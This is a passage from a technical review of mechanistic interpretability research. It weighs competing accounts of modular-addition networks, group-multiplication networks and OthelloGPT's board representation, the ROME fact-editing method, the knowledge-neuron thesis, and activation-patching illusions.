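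The authors withdrew the paper from the preprint server on 2 December 2025. The only reason in the record is "Need to be refined". They did not say which claims they were giving up or whether any test had failed, so readers can't tell whether the problem lay in the theory, the experiments or the write-up.

Later sources disagree about the paper. The March 2026 survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* still presents the toxicity theory as an explanation of repetition. *Verdict*, a web page that classifies mechanistic claims, lists the theory as disconfirmed. It also attributes the withdrawal to "methodological concerns", a reason that does not appear in the record.

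A separate experiment in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) partly supports the idea. It ablated heads at the point where a model began to repeat itself. Removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced repetition, but removing more brought some of it back. Removing random heads also reduced repetition somewhat, so part of the reduction may come from disturbing the model in any way.

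## Small networks trained on arithmetic, group multiplication and Othello

Researchers can't easily tell which account of in-context learning is right, because nobody knows in advance what algorithm a language model should use. They have therefore also trained small networks on tasks with exact rules, where they can run every input, or nearly every kind of input, and study individual weights. Even so, different teams have explained very similar networks in different ways.

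### The clock algorithm

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Given two numbers a and b, the network assigns a logit to every candidate answer c from 0 to 112. They concluded that the network treats numbers as angles, a method later researchers named the clock algorithm.

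The algorithm works at several frequencies. For one frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The steps are:

1. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and represent b in the same way.
2. Add the two angles with these identities:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Score every candidate c with a third identity:
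   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so wrapping around needs no extra step.

At a single frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network solves this by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would total 5 and the wrong one only 1.4.

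A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network perform much worse, while deleting all the others reduced its loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, and reported broadly similar results for other small transformers.

### The pizza algorithm

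Step 2 of the clock multiplies numbers computed from a by numbers computed from b. Attention makes this possible because the network multiplies the information it copies by attention weights that depend on the input. If these weights are fixed, the network can only add the representations of a and b before they reach its neurons. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained both kinds of network to add modulo 59 and found that the one with fixed attention used a different method.

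That network averages the two points on the circle. The average is:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second bracket is a direction that depends only on the sum, and the number in front is a length that depends only on the difference. All pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and the regions around these lines look like pizza slices.

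The number in front can be negative, which puts the point on the opposite side of the centre. Neurons deal with this by computing absolute values, and they double the angle by using the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. This needs no multiplication of inputs. The two algorithms end with different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock always gives the right answer a score of 1, while the pizza's score for it depends on the difference between the two inputs. On a 12-hour dial with k = 1, both 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 come to 1. The clock gives that answer a score of 1 for both sums, but the pizza gives it 0.97 for the first and 0.26 for the second. When the inputs are directly opposite each other on the dial, such as 1 and 7, the pizza gives every candidate answer a score of 0, so a network that uses it needs several circles.

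Zhong and colleagues tested for this dependence with a measure called distance irrelevance, which is the spread in the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by the spread among all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference determines the logit and near 1 if the difference has no effect. A second measure, gradient symmetry, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the representations of a and b. In the pizza algorithm, the logit responds to both in the same way, but in the clock algorithm it generally does not.

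| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetry | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula explained 75%. A formula can therefore account for most of a network's output and still describe the wrong algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) confirms this with artificial data. The clock's formulas explained 81% of the variance in outputs generated by the pizza algorithm.

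Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between the two extremes. Networks with more attention tended to use the clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. This narrows the clock account to networks with enough attention. The narrowing is legitimate because the clock's need for multiplication explains the boundary, and because the researchers checked the boundary on many new networks.

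Both algorithms need numbers arranged in circles, but only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed Zhong and colleagues' strict test for this. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers in lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition and cites Zhong and colleagues' study as an example, although most of the networks in that study did not pass the test.

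### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They had started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. They expected networks to break up sums this way when the modulus has factors, by learning frequencies that divide it.

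Early results supported this hypothesis, but the networks often learned only one frequency that divided the modulus, along with several that did not. The neurons for both kinds of frequency also behaved alike. McCracken and colleagues therefore relaxed the hypothesis so that each neuron responds to a set of answers close together on its circle, instead of to answers with exactly the same remainder. Neurons with different frequencies pick out different sets, and only the right answer is in all of them.

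This redescription is weaker than the original, which is usually a bad sign. The new account is a template that both the clock and the pizza fit, so finding either one in a network could not refute it. It does make a testable claim about the number of frequencies, however. If the frequencies are random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, as long as the number of frequencies m satisfies:

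m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, with ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough, and a modulus ten times larger needs only two more. The researchers trained networks on moduli of very different sizes and found this slow, logarithmic growth in all the architectures they compared. One type of network is an exception. With a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the numbers, it uses about n/2 frequencies, and the researchers do not know why.

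They also found that the input to almost every first-layer neuron is close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no multiplication. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that with random phases and enough of these neurons, the network's answer is almost certain to be right. The account therefore explains at least how a network could compute the answer.

Several of the same researchers followed this up in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and looked at all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the neurons' inputs formed a filled disc, as averaging predicts, rather than the bare circle the clock predicts, and the neurons were most active when a and b were close together. They concluded that the clock is possible in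 theory but does not occur naturally.

Other measurements in the same paper make that conclusion look too strong. The statistical distance between networks with fixed and learned attention is still 0.77 for gradient symmetry, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also contain a term in the sum a + b, which averaging alone can't produce. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute this term to attention weakly providing the multiplication that the clock needs. The evidence fits a gradual mixture better than two separate algorithms or a single one, and Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that hybrids exist.

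Ruling out the pizza algorithm doesn't establish the clock algorithm either. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* score between 0.976 and 0.990 on distance irrelevance, which makes the pizza algorithm very unlikely. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also got high scores from networks that have no attention and keep the representations of a and b separate.

### Representations and cosets

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members, where each member has an inverse that undoes it. A more complex example is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two members means doing one rearrangement after the other. Researchers train a network to take two members, x and y, and output the result of combining them.

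Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock to all such groups. Matrices can represent the members of a group, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two members. On this account, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate z. The score for z is the trace of the final matrix (the sum of the numbers on its diagonal), which is highest when z is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. The trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2cos θ, so the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

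In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined the same kind of network on the same task and described a process of elimination instead. A coset is the set formed by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed member of the full group. In S5, the 24 rearrangements that send object 1 to position 3 are a coset. A neuron might stay near zero when the right answer is among these 24, and otherwise become active and lower their scores relative to the other candidates. Enough neurons of this kind leave only one possible answer.

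In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues pointed out gaps in both accounts. The representation account did not explain how neurons multiply matrices. The coset account specified only some properties of the weights, and many networks with those properties would get the answers wrong.

Stander and colleagues supported the coset account by intervening on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true and got results in the same direction, so the interventions were not a severe test in Mayo's sense.

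Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. For each representation the network uses, it learns a small set of vectors that the matrices only swap among themselves. In one important representation of S5, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. The contributions of all the pairs add up to a score for z that depends only on how z differs from the right answer.

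This replacement keeps what the earlier accounts got right. If the weights from one input to a neuron have both the property that Chughtai and colleagues observed and the one that Stander and colleagues observed, they must have the new structure. The replacement also explains a puzzling finding by Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another. The common one needs at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 100 because the smallest set for the rare one has ten vectors. Ranking all the representations by how often networks learn them gives an order that matches the size of these sets. Wu and colleagues appear to have built their account from the structure of the weights. If so, explaining this known pattern also counts in the account's favour under Zahar's rule.

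The account still doesn't predict which representations a particular network will learn. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this varies with the random starting weights and that researchers find out only after training.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts with a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The method turns an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy:

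1. Use the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network, which follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a minimum for the margin by which the right answer beats every wrong answer in the idealised copy.
3. Calculate a maximum for how much the real network could reduce that margin by departing from the copy.
4. Count the share of input pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must get all of these right.

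If the margin is 6 and the real network can reduce it by at most 2, the right answer is certain to win. If the reduction could be as large as 9, the program can't guarantee anything for that pair, even if the network gets it right. The program uses the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so large gaps produce a weak bound. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because step 3 uses the network's real weights.

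The program's running time also matters. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of S5 members gives its exact accuracy without any explanation, so if a program gives a good bound but takes just as long, the explanation has not helped. A good explanation should save work by showing that many cases are the same. In the account of Wu and colleagues, the scores in the idealised copy depend only on how a candidate differs from the right answer, so checking one pair of inputs covers all of them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the two requirements as accuracy and simplicity, and notes a trade-off between them.

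Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, with these results:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| New account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| New account, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | not reported separately |

They could not get a useful bound from either earlier account alone. Their own account gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for about half. They inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the account. In some, a vector that should have been the same for every pair of vectors varied. In others, neurons for some of the pairs were missing. They learned from the failed proofs which networks they did not understand, and restricted their claim to roughly half of the networks.

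A bound of 0% is weaker evidence against an explanation than it looks, because the fault may lie in how the explanation was translated into a program. Wu and colleagues wrote the program for the coset account, a rival to their own, and concede that their translation may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A high bound doesn't have this problem, because it is a theorem about the real network. Compact proofs are therefore better at confirming explanations than at refuting them. Wu and colleagues think the reverse is true of interventions.

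### Black and white or mine and yours

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on lists of moves to predict legal next moves. The network never receives the rules or a picture of the board.

Li and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations, to find out whether the Othello network keeps track of the board. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations, while a non-linear probe is a small neural network that can detect more complicated patterns. They trained both kinds to label each square as black, white or empty. The non-linear probe's accuracy reached 98.7%, while the linear probe's was only about 75%. They concluded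 that the network represents the board non-linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same network and activations but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy.

Linear probes trained on the old black-and-white labels missed this because the players alternate turns. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can't give that product, but a non-linear probe can compute it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison and found that the linear black-and-white probe did no better than expected from knowing only which squares are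 occupied.

Better probe accuracy alone would not have shown that the new description was right, because a probe can read information that the network never uses. But the new description made a riskier prediction than the old one. If a fixed direction in the activations means "this square is mine", then adding that direction should make the network treat the disc as having changed sides and predict legal moves for the altered board. A non-linear representation does not imply that any fixed direction would do this. Li and colleagues had needed repeated adjustments, guided by their non-linear probe, to edit the board.

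Nanda and colleagues ran 1,000 such tests and counted the moves that the network wrongly included or left out, compared with the legal moves on the altered board:

| Edit | No intervention | Adjustments guided by the non-linear probe | Adding one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The prediction succeeded, even for erasing discs, which Li and colleagues had not tried, so the redescription was progressive. Some attention heads also attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's, which fits the new labels. Baldwin later rebuilt the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (2024) and got almost perfect edits.

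Nanda and colleagues added the direction at every layer, so their results alone don't show where the network uses the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) argues that several layers may build and use the board at the same time, in which case controlling it may require edits at more than one layer.

### A bag of heuristics

A natural account of OthelloGPT is that it first works out the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. If so, the full board should be correct at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by recording the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest layer at which the predicted moves were all correct. From about move 30, the network increasingly had the right moves before it had the full board. Looser criteria for a correct board gave similar results.

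The researchers reported this as a failed prediction and added to their original account by proposing that the network has several circuits. Late in the game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a simple shortcut might find them without the whole board. Editing the network's board in these positions still changed the moves as expected, with only 0.112 errors on average, which confirmed that the original circuit was still in use. The researchers only guessed at what the shortcut might be.

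In 2024, other researchers looked at how the network computes the board. OthelloGPT has only eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time, as a person would, for up to 60 moves. The researchers found rules that apply only to small parts of the board. One neuron roughly follows the rule that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule does not work for the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also makes mistakes when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, but later layers correct these mistakes.

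The network seems to work out legal moves from the board in a similar way. Neurons in three of the later layers almost perfectly detect about 75% of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. Switching off such a neuron in the middle and later layers, apart from the last, lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. The researchers' best guess was that the network is a "bag of independent heuristics", though they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

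This replaces the picture of a network that first updates its board and then predicts moves, but the finding about "mine" and "yours" still stands because it concerns what the network represents, not how it computes it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes the network as working in those two steps, leaving out the late-game exception. The network ranks an illegal move first in about 0.01% of positions. The heuristics account suggests that these should be unusual positions in which one rule makes a mistake and no later rule corrects it. The researchers suggested examining these errors in future work.

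## Locating facts in a model and editing them

The edits to OthelloGPT were good evidence for the "mine" and "yours" description because the older description gave no reason to expect them to work. Researchers have also edited language models to confirm claims about where the models store facts. Those edits are weaker evidence because they work in almost any layer.

The best-known claim about where facts are located in a model comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The paper proposes that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention heads in later layers then copy the answer to the end of the prompt.

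### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues based the account on causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it works like this:

1. Run the model normally and save its internal values.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the encoding of "Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
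3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved value at one token and one layer. Do this for every token and layer, and note which restorations bring "Seattle" back.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, put the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (normal probability − probability with noise)

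On a similar prompt, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise, a drop of 0.922. If restoring some value raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.463, a gain of 0.462, the tracing effect for that value would be 0.462 / 0.922, or 0.50.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. The researchers had expected large effects at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, but the effect at this earlier token was a new finding.

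### The ROME edit

To test the account, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP. An MLP's first matrix turns its input into neuron activations, and its second matrix, W, turns those activations into an output. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which a pattern of activations k is the key and the output Wk is the value. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

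1. Find the key. Run the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the chosen MLP's activations at the last token.
2. Find a new value. Search for an output v that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that the key k produces v:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

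Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text. When the new matrix multiplies k, the added term contributes v − Wk, so the output is exactly v. Of all the changes that achieve this, the formula gives the one that least disturbs the values of other keys.

The edits worked well. In tests on 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the researchers rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it assigned the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the edited facts, but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

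Meng and colleagues then tried the edit at different tokens and layers. It generalised best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, roughly the location tracing had identified. They concluded that they understood "not only *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

### Edits away from the traced layer

If tracing finds the layer that holds a fact, and ROME replaces the fact there, an edit should work best in the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, which can agree even when tracing does not help choose the layer to edit for any individual fact. Hase and colleagues instead compared tracing effects with edit success for each fact separately.

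"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. The paper measured an edit's success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. The account predicts a clearly positive correlation between tracing effect and edit success, but at layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

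The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing adds almost nothing once the layer is known.

These figures should be read with care because ROME's success varied little between layers. It averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% may reflect failures in the last layer. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with fine-tuning and with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers, and when they varied the editing task. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. Checks with a second model, a second set of facts and another way of locating facts gave similar results.

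The high success rates are the main problem for the original argument, because editing the traced layer would very probably have succeeded even if the fact had been elsewhere. In Mayo's terms, the edit was therefore not a severe test of the location claim. A successful intervention confirms a proposed mechanism only if the intervention would probably have failed under a different mechanism. The OthelloGPT edits come closer to meeting that condition.

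Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could hold any fact equally well. This weakens their own test because, if it is true, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold the fact, but not that it held the fact before the edit. The conjecture explains why edits succeed across the middle layers regardless of the tracing results, but not why they also succeed at layers 1 and 25.

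### Why tracing and editing disagree

Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing finds where a model's internal values carry information about a fact, which need not be the best place to edit it. They tested this explanation by making the editing task more like tracing. In the closest version, the edit had to make the model give the right answer even with noise on the subject's name. Tracing results then predicted editing success slightly better, but still added only about 3 points. If the difference between tracing and editing fully explained the poor predictions, removing most of it should have helped more.

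*Case Study*, an undated web page that assesses ROME and related claims, suggests that the traced MLPs may process the subject's identity without storing facts about it. Both this account and the storage account predict that damaging the MLPs would disrupt recall and that editing them would change the answer. But an edit that distorts the model's representation of the subject should disrupt recall of other facts about that subject more than an edit to a single stored fact would. *Case Study* cites reports of such side effects as support for its account.

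Another possibility is that an edit at one layer overrides a fact stored at another. A strong enough signal for "Paris" in the residual stream can determine the model's answer even if another layer still adds "Seattle". Step 2 of ROME searches for an output that produces "Paris", regardless of where "Seattle" came from. Hase and colleagues favoured this explanation but found it puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers can badly damage the model. Meng and colleagues had relied on a different study, which found that changing the order of the layers makes little difference.

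Each fact may also be spread across many layers. Hase and colleagues partly tested this by repeating their analysis on facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and got nearly identical results. Those results are evidence against this explanation only if tracing measures where facts are stored, which is the assumption in dispute. These explanations could all be partly true.

### Editing as a tool and the knowledge-neuron thesis

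Researchers who wanted to edit models had little reason to stop, since the edits worked. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a non-transformer language model. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) used ROME and three later methods, and describes them as building on the finding that early and middle MLPs are decisive for recall. The study ran causal tracing on its own two-layer model to check that assumption, found a larger effect in the first layer, and edited that layer. Given the results of Hase and colleagues, this check is poor evidence that the first layer is the right one to edit.

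Others challenged the idea that MLPs store knowledge at all. Dai and colleagues (2022) had claimed that a fact is stored in typically two to five "knowledge neurons", which they found by measuring how strongly each neuron influences the answer. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* In the language model BERT, they found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". The method located grammar about as sharply as it located facts, and in the same layers.

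Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which is merely more common with plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The effect was also too small to matter much, since editing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. In earlier tests on facts, success rates ranged from about 2% to 48%.

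ROME changes answers far more reliably, but Niu and colleagues found that its edits are narrow. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL answered "Rome" when asked for the capital but still wrote of Ottawa as Canada's capital. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". They also cite an earlier test of whether edits carry over to their implications. For example, a model edited to say that someone studied at Harvard should name Boston, not Dublin, as the city where they studied. Editing methods succeeded about 50% of the time on this test, compared with 90% on simple rephrasings.

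These failures are stronger evidence against calling what the model stores "knowledge" than against the lookup table account. Changing a table's entry for "toothache" would not change its entry for "tooth pain", and Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that reversing a fact requires a second edit. Niu and colleagues proposed instead that MLPs store "token expression patterns". This description fits the narrow edits, but it is vague about which phrasings an edit should affect, so it is hard to refute.

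They also found that the separation between an early MLP site and a late attention site disappeared when they traced grammatical choices, and that it was absent for many individual facts. The two-stage account may therefore describe the average across facts better than it describes each fact.

### Choosing layers by their role

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) maintained that location matters and blamed the method used to find it, causal tracing. Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the output, which they argued favours components that extract an answer from the residual stream over those that put it there. Editing the extraction step would leave the old fact in the model, and a differently worded question could still elicit it.

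They therefore looked for the layers that retrieve facts. For a set of facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes at every layer and chose the MLPs where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For more varied facts, they first identified the components that write the answer directly to the logits, then the MLPs that affect the answer most through those components. They edited three models of seven to nine billion parameters by fine-tuning only the chosen parts. To compare methods of choosing those parts, they kept the number of fine-tuned parameters the same for each method.

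The account predicted that edits to the lookup layers would hold up better under new kinds of question and be harder to undo. When the researchers assigned athletes a false sport and tested the models with multiple-choice questions, the lookup edits beat every other choice by more than 40%. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the lost facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

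Probes could also still recover the old sport almost perfectly from the early layers after edits guided by tracing, which supports the overwriting explanation. The probes are weaker evidence that lookup edits remove the fact, because the researchers had used similar probes to choose which layers to edit. The multiple-choice and retraining tests avoid that problem.

Guo and colleagues were justified in blaming the test, because they specified a fault in it and derived new predictions that could have failed. The advantage did not appear in every experiment. When they changed the sport of every athlete in one sport, most choices of component did about equally well. On the more varied facts, retraining recovered almost nothing, whichever components they had edited.

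Hase and colleagues measured how well an edit installs a new answer, while Guo and colleagues mainly measured whether the old answer could return, so their results do not contradict each other. The edit's location may matter little for installing a new answer but a good deal for keeping the old one from returning, which is more important to anyone trying to remove dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

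### Facts spread over related neurons

Shone and Dunlap's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), made a broader case for studying individual neurons. They looked at what makes each neuron active and what it adds to the model's output, and tested their explanations by switching neurons off. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, contrary to the claim that a handful hold each fact. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap concluded that facts are distributed across neurons but still interpretable.

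One neuron in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model adds "John" to two unrelated answers, the names of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the evangelist who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes part of each answer, so it would be misleading to say that it stores either fact.

The finding suggests that a model reaches the same answer by several routes rather than storing it in one place, which would help explain why tracing a fact to one layer is so little help in choosing where to edit. But needing to change many neurons does not by itself show that the intact model needs them all, because some may compensate when others are off, as the backup heads do in the name circuit. The related concepts are also weaker evidence if neurons that play no part in a fact often represent something related to it. A stricter test would use the neurons' concepts to predict which other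 facts a model will get wrong when those neurons are switched off.

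## Disputes over whether the test was at fault

ROME's edits worked in almost any layer, so their success could not show where a model stores a fact. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) proposed that such edits can succeed because an intervention can change a model's answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. On this view, the test is at fault, and the same fault affects other accounts that researchers had supported in the same way.

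### Patching a single direction

Activation patching usually copies the whole output of a head or an MLP. But a model may represent something as a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons, as OthelloGPT does with "mine" and "yours". Researchers therefore also patch one direction at a time. They copy the part of the activation that lies along the direction and leave the rest alone:

patched = base + (source·v − base·v) × v

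Here v is a direction of length 1, and the product source·v measures how far the source activation extends along it.

Suppose a component holds two numbers, x1 and x2, and the output is simply x2. On the base prompt the component holds (−1, 0), and on the source prompt it holds (1, 0). So x1 differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, while x2 could change the output but is 0 both times. Patching along v = (1, 1)/√2 works like this:

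1. The source extends 1/√2 along v and the base extends −1/√2, a difference of √2.
2. Multiplying v by √2 gives (1, 1).
3. Adding that to the base gives (0, 1), so the output changes from 0 to 1.

The patch along v works only because v links x1 and x2, so that the difference in x1 changes x2. Patching x1 alone, x2 alone or the whole component leaves the output at 0, and x2 never carried any information. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that v carries the information the model uses.

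Makelov and colleagues call a direction like x1 causally disconnected and one like x2 dormant. They expect many MLPs to contain both. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside it have no effect on anything later.

They looked for the problem in the name circuit. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name to the name movers in layers 9 and 10. The MLP in layer 8 sits between them, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect, in this case switching the model to the wrong name. They ran the search in the MLP and again in the residual stream just after layer 8:

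| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model scores the wrong name higher on average after the patch, and a negative fall means the patch raised the right name's score relative to the wrong one's. When the disconnected part is removed, the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect, while the MLP direction loses more than two thirds.

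The best evidence against the MLP direction comes from a control that the same three researchers described in an earlier post, *An Interpretability Illusion for Activation Patching*. They ran DAS on an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output matched the size of the real MLP's. They then added the change that the patch made in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the trained MLP did. The search would therefore have succeeded whatever layer 8 had learned, so it was not a severe test of the claim that layer 8 represents the name's position.

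The same argument applies to facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that made the model assign one landmark's location to another, and the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. They also showed that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention on a single direction. That intervention also had almost no effect once they removed the direction's disconnected part. This would explain why ROME works in layers that may not store the fact, an anomaly that Hase and colleagues reported before the dormant-pathway argument existed.

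### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion" but did not dispute the measurements. Their own direction in the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers and their MLP direction about 4%, close to the original figures.

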